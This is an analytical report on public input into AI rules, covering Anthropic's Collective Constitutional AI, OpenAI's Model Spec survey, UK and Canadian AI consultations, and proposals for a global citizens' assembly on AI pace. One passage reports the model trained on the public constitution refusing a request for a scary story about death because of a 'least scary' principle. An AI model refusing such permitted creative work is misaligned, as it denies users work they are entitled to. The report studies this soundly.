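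Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report 1,002 participants, although the two opinion groups in their results add up to 1,094. They chose the sample to match US adults by age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance it by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic tools. The sample was also less representative because they admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. They added this filter because pilots without it had attracted more spam, but it excluded people who had never thought about chatbots, even those whose employers were about to install one.

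Participants used a modified version of Polis. The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

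The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both opinion groups. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced a public constitution of 75 principles.

The smaller opinion group, with 386 people, could keep out a statement that the 708 people in the larger group liked, so the process wasn't quite the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects to. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection. The method also tended to discard statements people disagreed about. One statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, so the public's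 model received no instruction on this long-standing political dispute.

Huang and colleagues found roughly 50% overlap between the concepts in the public's text and in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Anthropic's text included principles on suitability for children and on not giving medical advice, which had no close match in the public's text.

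### What the public's rules did to the model

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the model with the public's constitution and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings differed by a barely significant amount, but it is hard to tell which model did better because Huang and colleagues label the scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

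The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, which gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

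The researchers also tried prompts designed to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution said it had no view, while the model trained on the public constitution explained why the landings were real. Asked for a very scary story about death, the Anthropic model wrote one and the public model refused. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response that is "least scary", and the people who voted for that probably weren't thinking of requests for scary fiction.

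Other principles leave even more to interpretation. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", so the model must decide what counts as good. Another favours going along with the user's questions "without filter", while several favour avoiding harm, and nobody asked the participants which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

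This also affects how much weight to give the high level of agreement among participants. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". But few people of any party would vote against an AI being honest or respectful, and the researchers themselves note that people who share a principle may disagree about what it requires. The moon landing question was a better test of objectivity than any vote on the word, but participants never saw examples like it before voting.

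### How much reached Claude

The organisers told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab" and that the chatbot would be widely used, but the model trained on their constitution was an experiment. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution. That was a real change to a widely used product, but one principle is little to take from 1,127 statements, and participants could reasonably have expected more given what they were told.

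The public seems to have had little or no input into the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", which could mean almost anyone. Landemore describes a small internal team with a few outside experts, which suggests that Anthropic sought expert advice rather than running a public process.

According to Fortune (2026), the constitution has also changed from a list of principles in 2023 to a detailed explanation of what Claude is, how it should behave and which values it should have. Anthropic wants the model to apply broad principles to new situations instead of following rules mechanically. People can vote on a list line by line, but it is much harder to assemble a long, reasoned text from separate votes. A public version of the new constitution would probably need a citizens' assembly, or something like the drafting committee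 that Beltoft and colleagues propose for Denmark.

### OpenAI compares its Model Spec with public opinion

In August 2025 OpenAI published the most detailed comparison so far between a company's rules for its models and the preferences of people outside the company. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English, though they could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI worked through the following steps:

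1. It prepared prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, and generated four possible responses to each.
2. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked the four responses, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good response.
3. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.
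4. OpenAI looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings and drafted changes to the Spec that might reduce them. Researchers drafted some changes and an automated system drafted others.
5. Staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

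The 80% measures how far participants agreed with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how many of them approve of the Spec, which they never saw. OpenAI used its GPT-5 Thinking model and warns that the choice of model affects the interpretation. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have partly predicted what people would like regardless of what the Spec says. The figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case random guessing would score 50%. The result is still decent evidence that the Spec isn't very far from what these participants wanted.

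The automated drafting also had weaknesses. In one conversation, the system failed to infer, as a researcher could, that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, describes how OpenAI handled three of the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

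OpenAI clarified its rule on political content. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", keeps the ban on manipulation, and adds that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. A user can therefore ask for a speech supporting a particular candidate.

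OpenAI deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, and the company already intended to move toward allowing erotica, but OpenAI wanted to do more research and product work on safeguards first.

Many participants favoured allowing political content tailored more closely to its audience, but OpenAI refused, citing the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale.

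That is a good reason, because someone who ranks four responses to one prompt can't see what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of messages, each written for a different voter. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. But OpenAI designed the task that way, and could have shown participants the evidence on political targeting and asked them again, much as a deliberative poll does. Staff weighed that evidence instead, so nobody knows whether it would have changed participants' minds.

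OpenAI also said that it would be less likely to adopt a proposal if it affected instructions with more authority in the Model Spec. Hard rules that users and developers cannot override rank at the top, and defaults that they can change rank lower. There is a safety case for this approach, since some hard rules guard against catastrophic misuse. But it gave participants the most influence over settings that users can often change for themselves, and the least over rules that they have no other way to challenge.

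On the Democracy Levels this is a level 1 exercise, because nothing in the Spec would have changed if OpenAI's staff had done nothing.

### Has OpenAI asked again?

OpenAI appears not to have repeated the full comparison. In February 2025, six months before it published the survey, it reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Spec, but these studies may have involved the same participants as the survey.

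In the closest follow-up, *CoVal*, published in January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 data to study why people preferred some responses to others. They turned participants' criteria into a scoring checklist for each of 986 prompts, then tested a sample of the checklists on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. Given two responses, the checklists picked the one an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, and the one ranked higher in the group's combined ordering about 75% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues present the work as a research tool and report no changes to the Model Spec.

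Their examples also show how a seemingly neutral process can produce a contested view. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short checklist for that prompt, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold that view and many religious parents do not, so a model can't affirm it and stay neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short checklists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and that the criteria are not OpenAI's own. If a company trained a model on the checklist without disclosing this, users would have little way of knowing that the view came from a particular group of survey participants.

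OpenAI still makes decisions about its Model Spec internally. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final text. It also says that public feedback has led to many changes and that OpenAI is investing in collective alignment. These practices don't oblige OpenAI to ask the public before it changes a rule.

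### The charge of market research

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that OpenAI's grants programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". Participants could only advise, and the experiments were not connected to decisions about releasing models, which the institute believes OpenAI makes to pursue growth. It also points to OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, a decision of obvious public interest that the exercise left out. It criticises Collective Constitutional AI on similar grounds, because the constitution affected only part of the training and participants had to accept everything else as it was.

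The comparison with market research is unfair in some respects. A firm that studies its customers usually keeps the results to itself, whereas both companies' researchers released their data, and OpenAI disclosed popular requests that it had turned down. Firms also use market research to learn what customers want so they can sell it to them, but OpenAI refused to provide the tailored political content that many participants wanted. The refusal shows that OpenAI was doing more than responding to demand, though it doesn't prove that the company was acting for the public's benefit, since avoiding a political scandal may also be good business.

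The critics are right about who held power. OpenAI's reviewers weighed participants' preferences against other considerations, including product changes already under way. Participants had no vote at that stage and could not appeal.

The companies' main reply is that some outside influence is better than none. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it presents the 2025 survey as an early experiment with a small sample. OpenAI also lets users adjust many of a model's defaults, which reduces the need for everyone to agree on one set of rules. Anthropic (2023) goes further, claiming that its method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency".

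The claim about transparency is the best supported. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the judgements of the paid raters who otherwise shape a model's behaviour. Representation improved somewhat, since a thousand screened Americans are more varied than a team at Anthropic. Accountability is much harder to find, because it normally means that someone can demand an explanation and impose a consequence, and the participants could do neither.

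### Questions that never came up

Huang and colleagues state that they did not address public input into a company's organisational or governance decisions, and they warn that their work could distract from the need for it. The design of their exercise made such input nearly impossible. If a participant had written that Anthropic should not release the model until independent testers had approved it, the moderators would have counted the statement as irrelevant under their rules, because no training could make a chatbot carry it out. OpenAI's participants had even less room to raise the subject, because they were responding to prompts the company had selected.

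The public discussed how a chatbot should behave, but neither exercise covered the decisions that determine whether there is a chatbot at all: whether the company should train a more powerful model, what safety evidence it should need before a release, which data it should use, and whether it should work for the military.

A company could reasonably leave these questions out of such a survey, because people who have spent a short time voting on statements or ranking responses have not heard the evidence they would need to answer them. That is a reason to take the questions to a citizens' assembly or a legislature, which neither company did as part of its exercise.

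## What changed when governments consulted the public about AI?

Britain's government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. It dropped the idea after almost everyone who replied to its consultation opposed it. Canada's government asked for ideas on a national AI strategy, then published one built around an aim that its minister had announced before the survey opened.

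Governments can ask about topics that the AI companies left out of their own exercises, and they can turn the answers into law. But both governments held open written consultations, so neither had to act on the responses.

### Britain asks about copyright

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, songs, pictures and web pages to train AI models. Under British law they generally need permission from whoever owns the copyright, with exceptions for purposes such as non-commercial research. From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 the government consulted on changing this. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) gives the four options and the results of the online survey:

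| Option | What it would do | Online respondents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Require developers to get a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Let developers copy works for data mining, including AI training, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| 3 (the government's preference) | Let developers copy works unless the owner opts out, with measures to make training data more transparent | 3% |

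The other 1.5% gave no preference. In all, the government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the online survey and 1,410 by email. It found that the emails generally leaned the same way as the survey responses.

The 88% describes the people who chose to respond, so it isn't an estimate of British public opinion. The government said the result partly reflected the many replies from individual creators and the creative industries, while most respondents from the technology sector preferred option 3 or option 2. A novelist who thinks an AI company has taken her books has a much stronger reason to fill in a long survey than someone who might one day get a slightly better chatbot.

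Campaigners also pushed for people to respond. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) reports that musicians released a silent album whose track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Just under a third of all responses followed templates that interested organisations had circulated. But these responses don't explain the size of the majority. Even if they had all come through the online survey and backed option 1, support for option 1 would still be above 80% without them.

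The government had presented option 3 as a compromise, but it learned from the written answers that the option had critics on both sides. Many creators argued that opting out would be impractical. Some people in AI and research objected that option 3 would still be stricter than the rules in other countries, so it would not make Britain competitive.

The government named its favourite option, but only 3% of respondents chose it. Most of them knew their own interests, and many had organisations advising them, so a declared preference might have more influence on people who had never considered the subject. Here, declaring a preference gave opponents a definite proposal to attack and let everyone see when the government changed its mind.

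### Britain drops its plan without adopting the winner

In March 2026, UK ministers announced in the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". They cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI industry and in other countries' laws. They did not adopt option 1 either. They said there was no consensus and that they would gather more evidence before reforming the law.

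For now, Britain is keeping its existing copyright law (option 0), which 7% of online respondents chose. Creators still have some protection, because that law already requires permission for most copying. But it does little about models trained abroad. Most respondents also wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on. The government agreed that more transparency would help, but proposed to develop "best practice" with industry and experts instead of legislating immediately.

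The government did side with the majority on one smaller question, which was whether to keep copyright protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. British law has protected these works since 1988. Most people who answered the question wanted to end that protection, and the government now proposes to do so.

The consultation was only one cause of the retreat. While it was open, Parliament was debating a data bill, and copyright became one of the main disputes. The resulting Act required ministers to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on them by 18 March 2026. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review credit a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. Without the campaign and the legal deadline, ministers could have ignored the survey much more easily.

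The claim that there was "no consensus" fairly describes the dispute between creators and technology firms, but it was also convenient for the government. The government had no published rule for weighing a lopsided sample, so it could decide how much the imbalance mattered after seeing the result. Ministers would presumably have been less concerned about who had replied if 88% had backed option 3.

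### Canada's 30-day sprint

On 26 September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a 30-day "national sprint" to prepare a new AI strategy. It consisted of a public survey, open from 1 to 31 October, and a task force of 28 experts. According to Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*, Solomon said the same day that the strategy would "drive economy-wide adoption and help build the strongest economy in the G7".

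The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran the survey. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reprints all 26 questions, which covered eight themes:

| Theme | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | "How does Canada retain and grow its AI research edge?" |
| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | "How will we know if Canada is meaningfully engaging with and adopting AI?" |
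| Commercialisation | 3 | How can Canada link research more closely to commercial products, "to meet strategic business needs"? |
| Growing Canadian companies and attracting investment | 4 | "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" |
| Safe AI and public trust | 3 | "What frameworks, standards, regulations and norms are needed" to make AI products trustworthy? |
| Education and skills | 3 | How can Canada improve AI literacy, "including awareness of AI's limitations and biases"? |
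| Infrastructure | 3 | How much "sovereign AI compute capacity" does Canada need to be secure and to grow? |
| Security | 3 | "What are the emerging security risks associated with AI", and how can Canada reduce them? |

Seventeen of the 26 questions concern research, adoption, commercialisation, company growth or infrastructure. None is about whether Canada should use more AI, or how quickly, and none mentions job losses, the natural environment or human rights.

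Some of the wording is also leading. A question about the "key barriers to AI adoption" implies that something is holding back firms that don't use AI, when some may have no use for it. Another asks how Canada can "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present". This mentions risks but still presents distrust as a problem to solve, and some respondents might think the distrust is justified.

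A supporter of strict regulation could answer the survey's question about frameworks and regulations without accepting any assumption about growth. All 26 questions were open-ended, so people could reject the premise, and many did. ISED's summary records warnings about an AI bubble, premature deployment and environmental harm. The survey therefore influenced which subjects people discussed more than it limited what they could say about them.

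More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in ISED's consultation. They gave over 64,600 answers, or fewer than six each on average, so the average participant skipped most of the survey. About 83% answered as individuals. Only 1,860 named the sector they worked in, and 35% of those were in IT, technology or cybersecurity. Of the roughly 3,100 who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. ISED called it the largest public consultation in its history, but its size doesn't make the respondents representative of the country.

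### The task force and the open letter

Solomon's task force leaned towards business. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 members, of whom 11 work for companies or an investment firm and one runs an industry association. Most of the others come from universities. One member is a researcher at a public-sector union and one heads a First Nations technology organisation, but nobody on the list represents a civil liberties or human rights group. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the original task force had no Black member, and that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black academics complained.

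Civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter. In the version dated 6 November 2025, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), they demanded an extension of the deadline to 2 February 2026, a more representative task force, and a rewritten survey. The signatories objected to the survey's "leading language" and to the priority it gave to business. They called the exercise a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda" and refused to take part.

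The complaint about time was well founded. Thirty days is short for a small charity that wants to consult its members, and Solomon's office later delayed the strategy from the end of 2025 to June 2026. If the government had granted the extension, it would still have had four months to read the answers.

The description "preordained" is partly right. Solomon had committed himself to economy-wide adoption before anyone could answer, and the government did not invite disagreement in any of its questions. But he announced this aim openly. A government may reasonably settle on a goal and ask the public only how to reach it, but it should not then claim that the public chose the goal.

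The boycott also made it easier for the government to overlook people who were worried about human rights, because they removed themselves from a sample that already included many people from the technology industry. *Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, another civil society letter, instead commended the government for launching the task force and consultation, and asked it to include more people.

### Four language models sort the answers

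Britain's government promised that people would read every response without using AI, and about 80 officials did so. It published its first figures almost ten months after the consultation closed. Canada's took about three months to publish a summary, using language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ISED describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. The system also labelled answers by question and by sentiment, meaning how positive or negative they were.
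2. Staff checked the work at several stages and made sure that the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category.
3. ISED ran the task force's 32 reports through the same system.
4. Staff drafted the public summary from the system's output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

ISED said this allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". The 90% success rate doesn't establish that, since it could still leave about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers in the wrong category. Random errors would matter little, but a model may well misclassify unusual objections more often than familiar requests for funding. ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it judged success.

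A summary could be unfair even if every answer were sorted correctly, because somebody still has to decide what to emphasise. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but gave no number for this or any other opinion. It could presumably have published some counts, since the system had labelled the answers by theme and sentiment.

The Canadian technology news site BetaKit searched the published answers for keywords to supply the missing numbers. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. By theme, 35% mentioned economic growth, 32% ethical harms, 27% environmental harms and 21% productivity. These figures are rough. An answer such as "ethical AI will be great for exports" may count as a concern about ethics, and some mentions of "environment" may echo a survey question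 about the "business enabling environment". Still, the count suggests that harms were about as prominent in people's minds as growth, even though the survey had far more questions about growth.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared ISED's account of the task force reports with summaries he generated with ChatGPT and Perplexity. He found that ISED had repeatedly softened the experts' advice. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms, but ISED's account made trust and safety look like a settled goal. ISED also toned down complaints that the government was too slow. Much of what it hid was impatience from people who wanted AI companies to grow faster, so the softening did not simply favour industry.

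Geist compared one set of AI summaries with another, so his own chatbots may have exaggerated the disagreements. But readers can check, because the government published all 32 reports and the public's answers. Scassa credits the government for publishing this material and for disclosing that it used AI, and suspects that such tools have been used in other consultations without disclosure.

Scassa noticed a similar softening in how the summary presents the public's views. In the body, respondents ask for "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance" and "strict liability laws". In the conclusion, she finds only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined rules, along with certification, audits and AI literacy. She slightly overstates this, because the conclusion still mentions strict liability in a sentence on security. But it omits the penalties, and she is right that it fits the direction the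 government was already taking.

The choice of models also created a conflict of interest. Cohere, a Canadian company, stood to benefit from a strategy of backing national champions. One of its models helped sort the public's answers while its chief AI officer sat on the task force, in the group on safety and public trust. Nothing suggests that this changed the result, but outsiders can't rule it out because ISED didn't publish what it asked each model to do.

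Canada had an alternative to relying on either four chatbots or 80 officials. Staff could have read a random sample of 1,000 answers and estimated how common each opinion was to within about three percentage points. The chatbots could then have searched the remaining answers for ideas missing from the sample. Canada could also have asked a single multiple-choice question, such as whether regulation or adoption should come first. The answers would have needed no interpretation, and Britain's 88% came from a question of that kind.

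### What the strategy says Canadians wanted

Canada released its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. In his opening message in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon cites the more than 11,000 submissions and writes, "This is exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted." The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

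No survey question covered such a target, and none appears in ISED's summary of the responses. According to that summary, respondents wanted useful applications in health care, farming and public services, but also urged a "cautious, evidence-based approach". A fivefold increase in eight years might be good policy, but the consultation doesn't seem to show that Canadians wanted it.

In surveys that the strategy cites, 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. The government concludes that low literacy and low trust are holding Canada back. Of the firms that don't use AI, 78% report that they don't see how it would benefit what they sell, and the government similarly calls this "a translation problem". Some of these firms have probably missed a good opportunity, but others may understand their own business well, and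 the government's explanation largely excludes that possibility.

When the strategy came out, Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "The question isn't whether AI will transform our lives. It will." Kuijper Dickson (2026) quotes him in *Trust AI, they say*, a sceptical editorial for a local Quebec newspaper. Even if he is right, there are still choices to make about how many businesses should use AI and what public money should support this.

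The government has a reasonable case. It is elected, Canadian firms use AI much less than firms in several comparable countries, and ministers are entitled to decide that this needs fixing. Respondents also got some of what they asked for. The strategy promises new privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, free AI training, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But its chapter on protecting Canadians contains no general law to regulate AI systems, the kind of rule many critics had in mind.

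Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such exercises are meant to provide "a flavour of what the discussion was". By that modest standard, the sprint succeeded. But the charge of laundering an agenda has some force, because Solomon wrote in his message that Canadians had requested the whole approach. He could have written that the government had decided to promote adoption and that the public had told it which protections to add.

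The British and Canadian governments each received around 11,000 replies from self-selected respondents, but treated them in opposite ways. British ministers had not wanted the answer they got, and pointed out who had replied. The Canadian survey produced no clear answer, but the minister cited the replies as the wishes of Canadians.

British respondents also had the advantage of responding to a specific government plan, which they could reject. Opposition to it was easy to count and embarrassing to ignore. Canadians were asked how to get more research, more companies and more trust, so they had no way to reject the strategy through their answers.

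### The People's Consultation

Critics of the sprint organised an alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, which opened on 21 January 2026 under a working group of civil society organisations and academics. Its supporters included the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the digital rights group OpenMedia and the Canadian Union of Public Employees, which also had a researcher on Solomon's task force.

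In some respects it was better designed than the sprint. It stayed open for about two months, its questions were optional, and it offered guides for people with different levels of knowledge and for groups that wanted to hold local discussions. The organisers invited views on "whether–and how–AI should be adopted", so people could question adoption itself. They also published the submissions in full, which avoided the problem of a misleading summary.

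But the organisers had already reached a conclusion on one of the main questions. The headline of ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), the launch statement on a civil liberties coalition's website, ends with "Government Regulation of AI Needed". The statement includes more than a dozen quotations from supporters, nearly all about harms, industry influence or the need for safeguards. A business owner who thought Canada was regulating too much would probably not have felt invited. The statement also claims that AI "rather than public officials" was assessing responses to the government's consultation, though ISED later reported that staff had checked the models' work.

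The People's Consultation on AI attracted 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Comparing this with 11,300 is a little unfair, because some submissions came from groups. Telecommunities Canada, a network of community internet organisations, based its *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026) on its members' online answers and a video discussion. Twelve of the submissions came from local discussions of this sort. Even so, most participants were people whom the organisers could reach and who shared their concerns.

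Several submissions warned about job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and another group suggested taxing companies that profit from adopting AI. A parents' group in Vancouver objected that public debate treats AI as inevitable. Marita (2026), who took part in one of the local discussions, looked through some of the submissions and found that many raised the same issues: governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright.

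These arguments are useful, but they don't show how widely Canadians share them. The organisers were more careful about this than their launch statement might suggest. When they sent the submissions to the prime minister on 30 March, they didn't claim to speak for the country. They described the submissions as the views of experts, advocates, affected communities and concerned constituents, and asked him to take them into account.

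OpenMedia was less careful with its August 2025 survey of its own supporters. It listed Solomon's four priorities in the introduction and then asked, "But what's missing from this list?" (OpenMedia, 2025). That wording implies that something is missing, much as the government's question about barriers implies that there are barriers. *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, also by OpenMedia, reported from the 3,020 replies that "Canadians are more concerned about AI's risks than its benefits". That may be right, but a survey of a campaign group's supporters can't establish it.

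It is also hard to tell whether the People's Consultation had any effect. The strategy promises privacy and online safety laws that many of the consultation's participants would welcome, but respondents to the official survey had also asked for stronger protections.

### Canada asks again

In its next AI consultation, the government gave respondents twice as long to reply and a discussion paper to read first, according to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). The consultation ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026 and asked about transparency, including how to label AI-generated content and track serious incidents. BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?* reports that the government again said it might use AI to process the replies.

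OpenMedia had boycotted the sprint's survey but took part this time. In its account of the submission, OpenMedia (2026) welcomes the process but objects to the government's plan for a new privacy regulator, because the regulator would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting investment in AI.

The complaint about who gets a seat also returned when Carney set up a national council in October 2026 to advise on the strategy. AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* welcomed the council but found no clearly designated civil society representative among its members. The council can advise on adoption, but the public consultation on transparency did not reopen the 60% target.

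## Could the public decide whether and how fast advanced AI is built?

The consultations run by AI companies and the British and Canadian governments never let the public decide whether anyone should build more powerful AI, or how quickly. People who want the public to have that power have proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly, a ban that would last until the public agreed to lift it, and laws that let governments block dangerous training. Each proposal has to deal with the fact that a decision in one country doesn't stop companies in another.

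### Two linked races

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Amodei called for models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Employees had already asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave*, 2026).

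The Trump administration refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the president's reason: "whoever wins AI, wins."

Landemore wrote her September essay on the pace of AI with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. They argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American companies are competing with each other and the United States is competing with China. The main argument companies and officials make against binding rules for American companies is that China will win if America slows down. That argument would no longer be persuasive if the two governments reached an agreement.

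The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more suspicious of the companies, and his *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) treats Amodei's call as never likely to succeed. Outsiders can see whether a company supports a rule that would bind it as well as its rivals, though they can't know what Amodei privately expected.

### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

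In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that a country or company gains by racing ahead. The table gives made-up payoffs for two countries, with country A's first in each pair. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing down and only 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 2 by racing. So A should do whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Both countries could end up slowing down or both could end up racing, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone.

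If B slows down with probability p, A expects a payoff of 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so A should slow down only if p is greater than two-thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more players. Suppose a company has four rivals, a single defector ruins the slowdown, and each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is about 66%, just below the two-thirds needed.

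Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. If each can see that the others are keeping to the agreement, none has a reason to break it.

Their argument depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3. A country then does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone doesn't help. Landemore and Tang reject that comparison because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks that winning the AI race is decisive and that the danger is small would value the lead much more.

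Inspections could still help in that case if they caught cheating early. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, soon enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves the cheat with 2. Cheating is then worth an average of 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. That is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement if q is more than one-third. So inspectors could miss some violations, as long as they caught more than a third of them before the lead became decisive.

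### An assembly as a trusted witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness that all parties find credible. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports would do little to reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

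Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. People chosen by lot from the whole world would have less reason than a company or a government to protect anyone's lead in AI.

Members of a global citizens' assembly would depend on experts for the facts. A teacher from Lagos and a farmer from Sichuan can't tell whether a data centre is secretly training a forbidden model. The assembly could choose the inspectors, set the thresholds and publish the findings, but each government would have to let the inspectors in.

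The make-up of the assembly could also cause problems. If its 1,000 seats were divided among countries by population, about 170 members would come from China and about 40 from the United States. Americans might object to having only 4% of the seats in an assembly that was judging mostly American companies. China's government could punish Chinese members for their votes. Secret ballots would help protect those members, but any change to the shares of seats would need a justification that both countries accepted.

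Tang thinks a sample of this size could be enough. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argued that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same things. Tang still wants to combine random samples with open local meetings and direct democracy.

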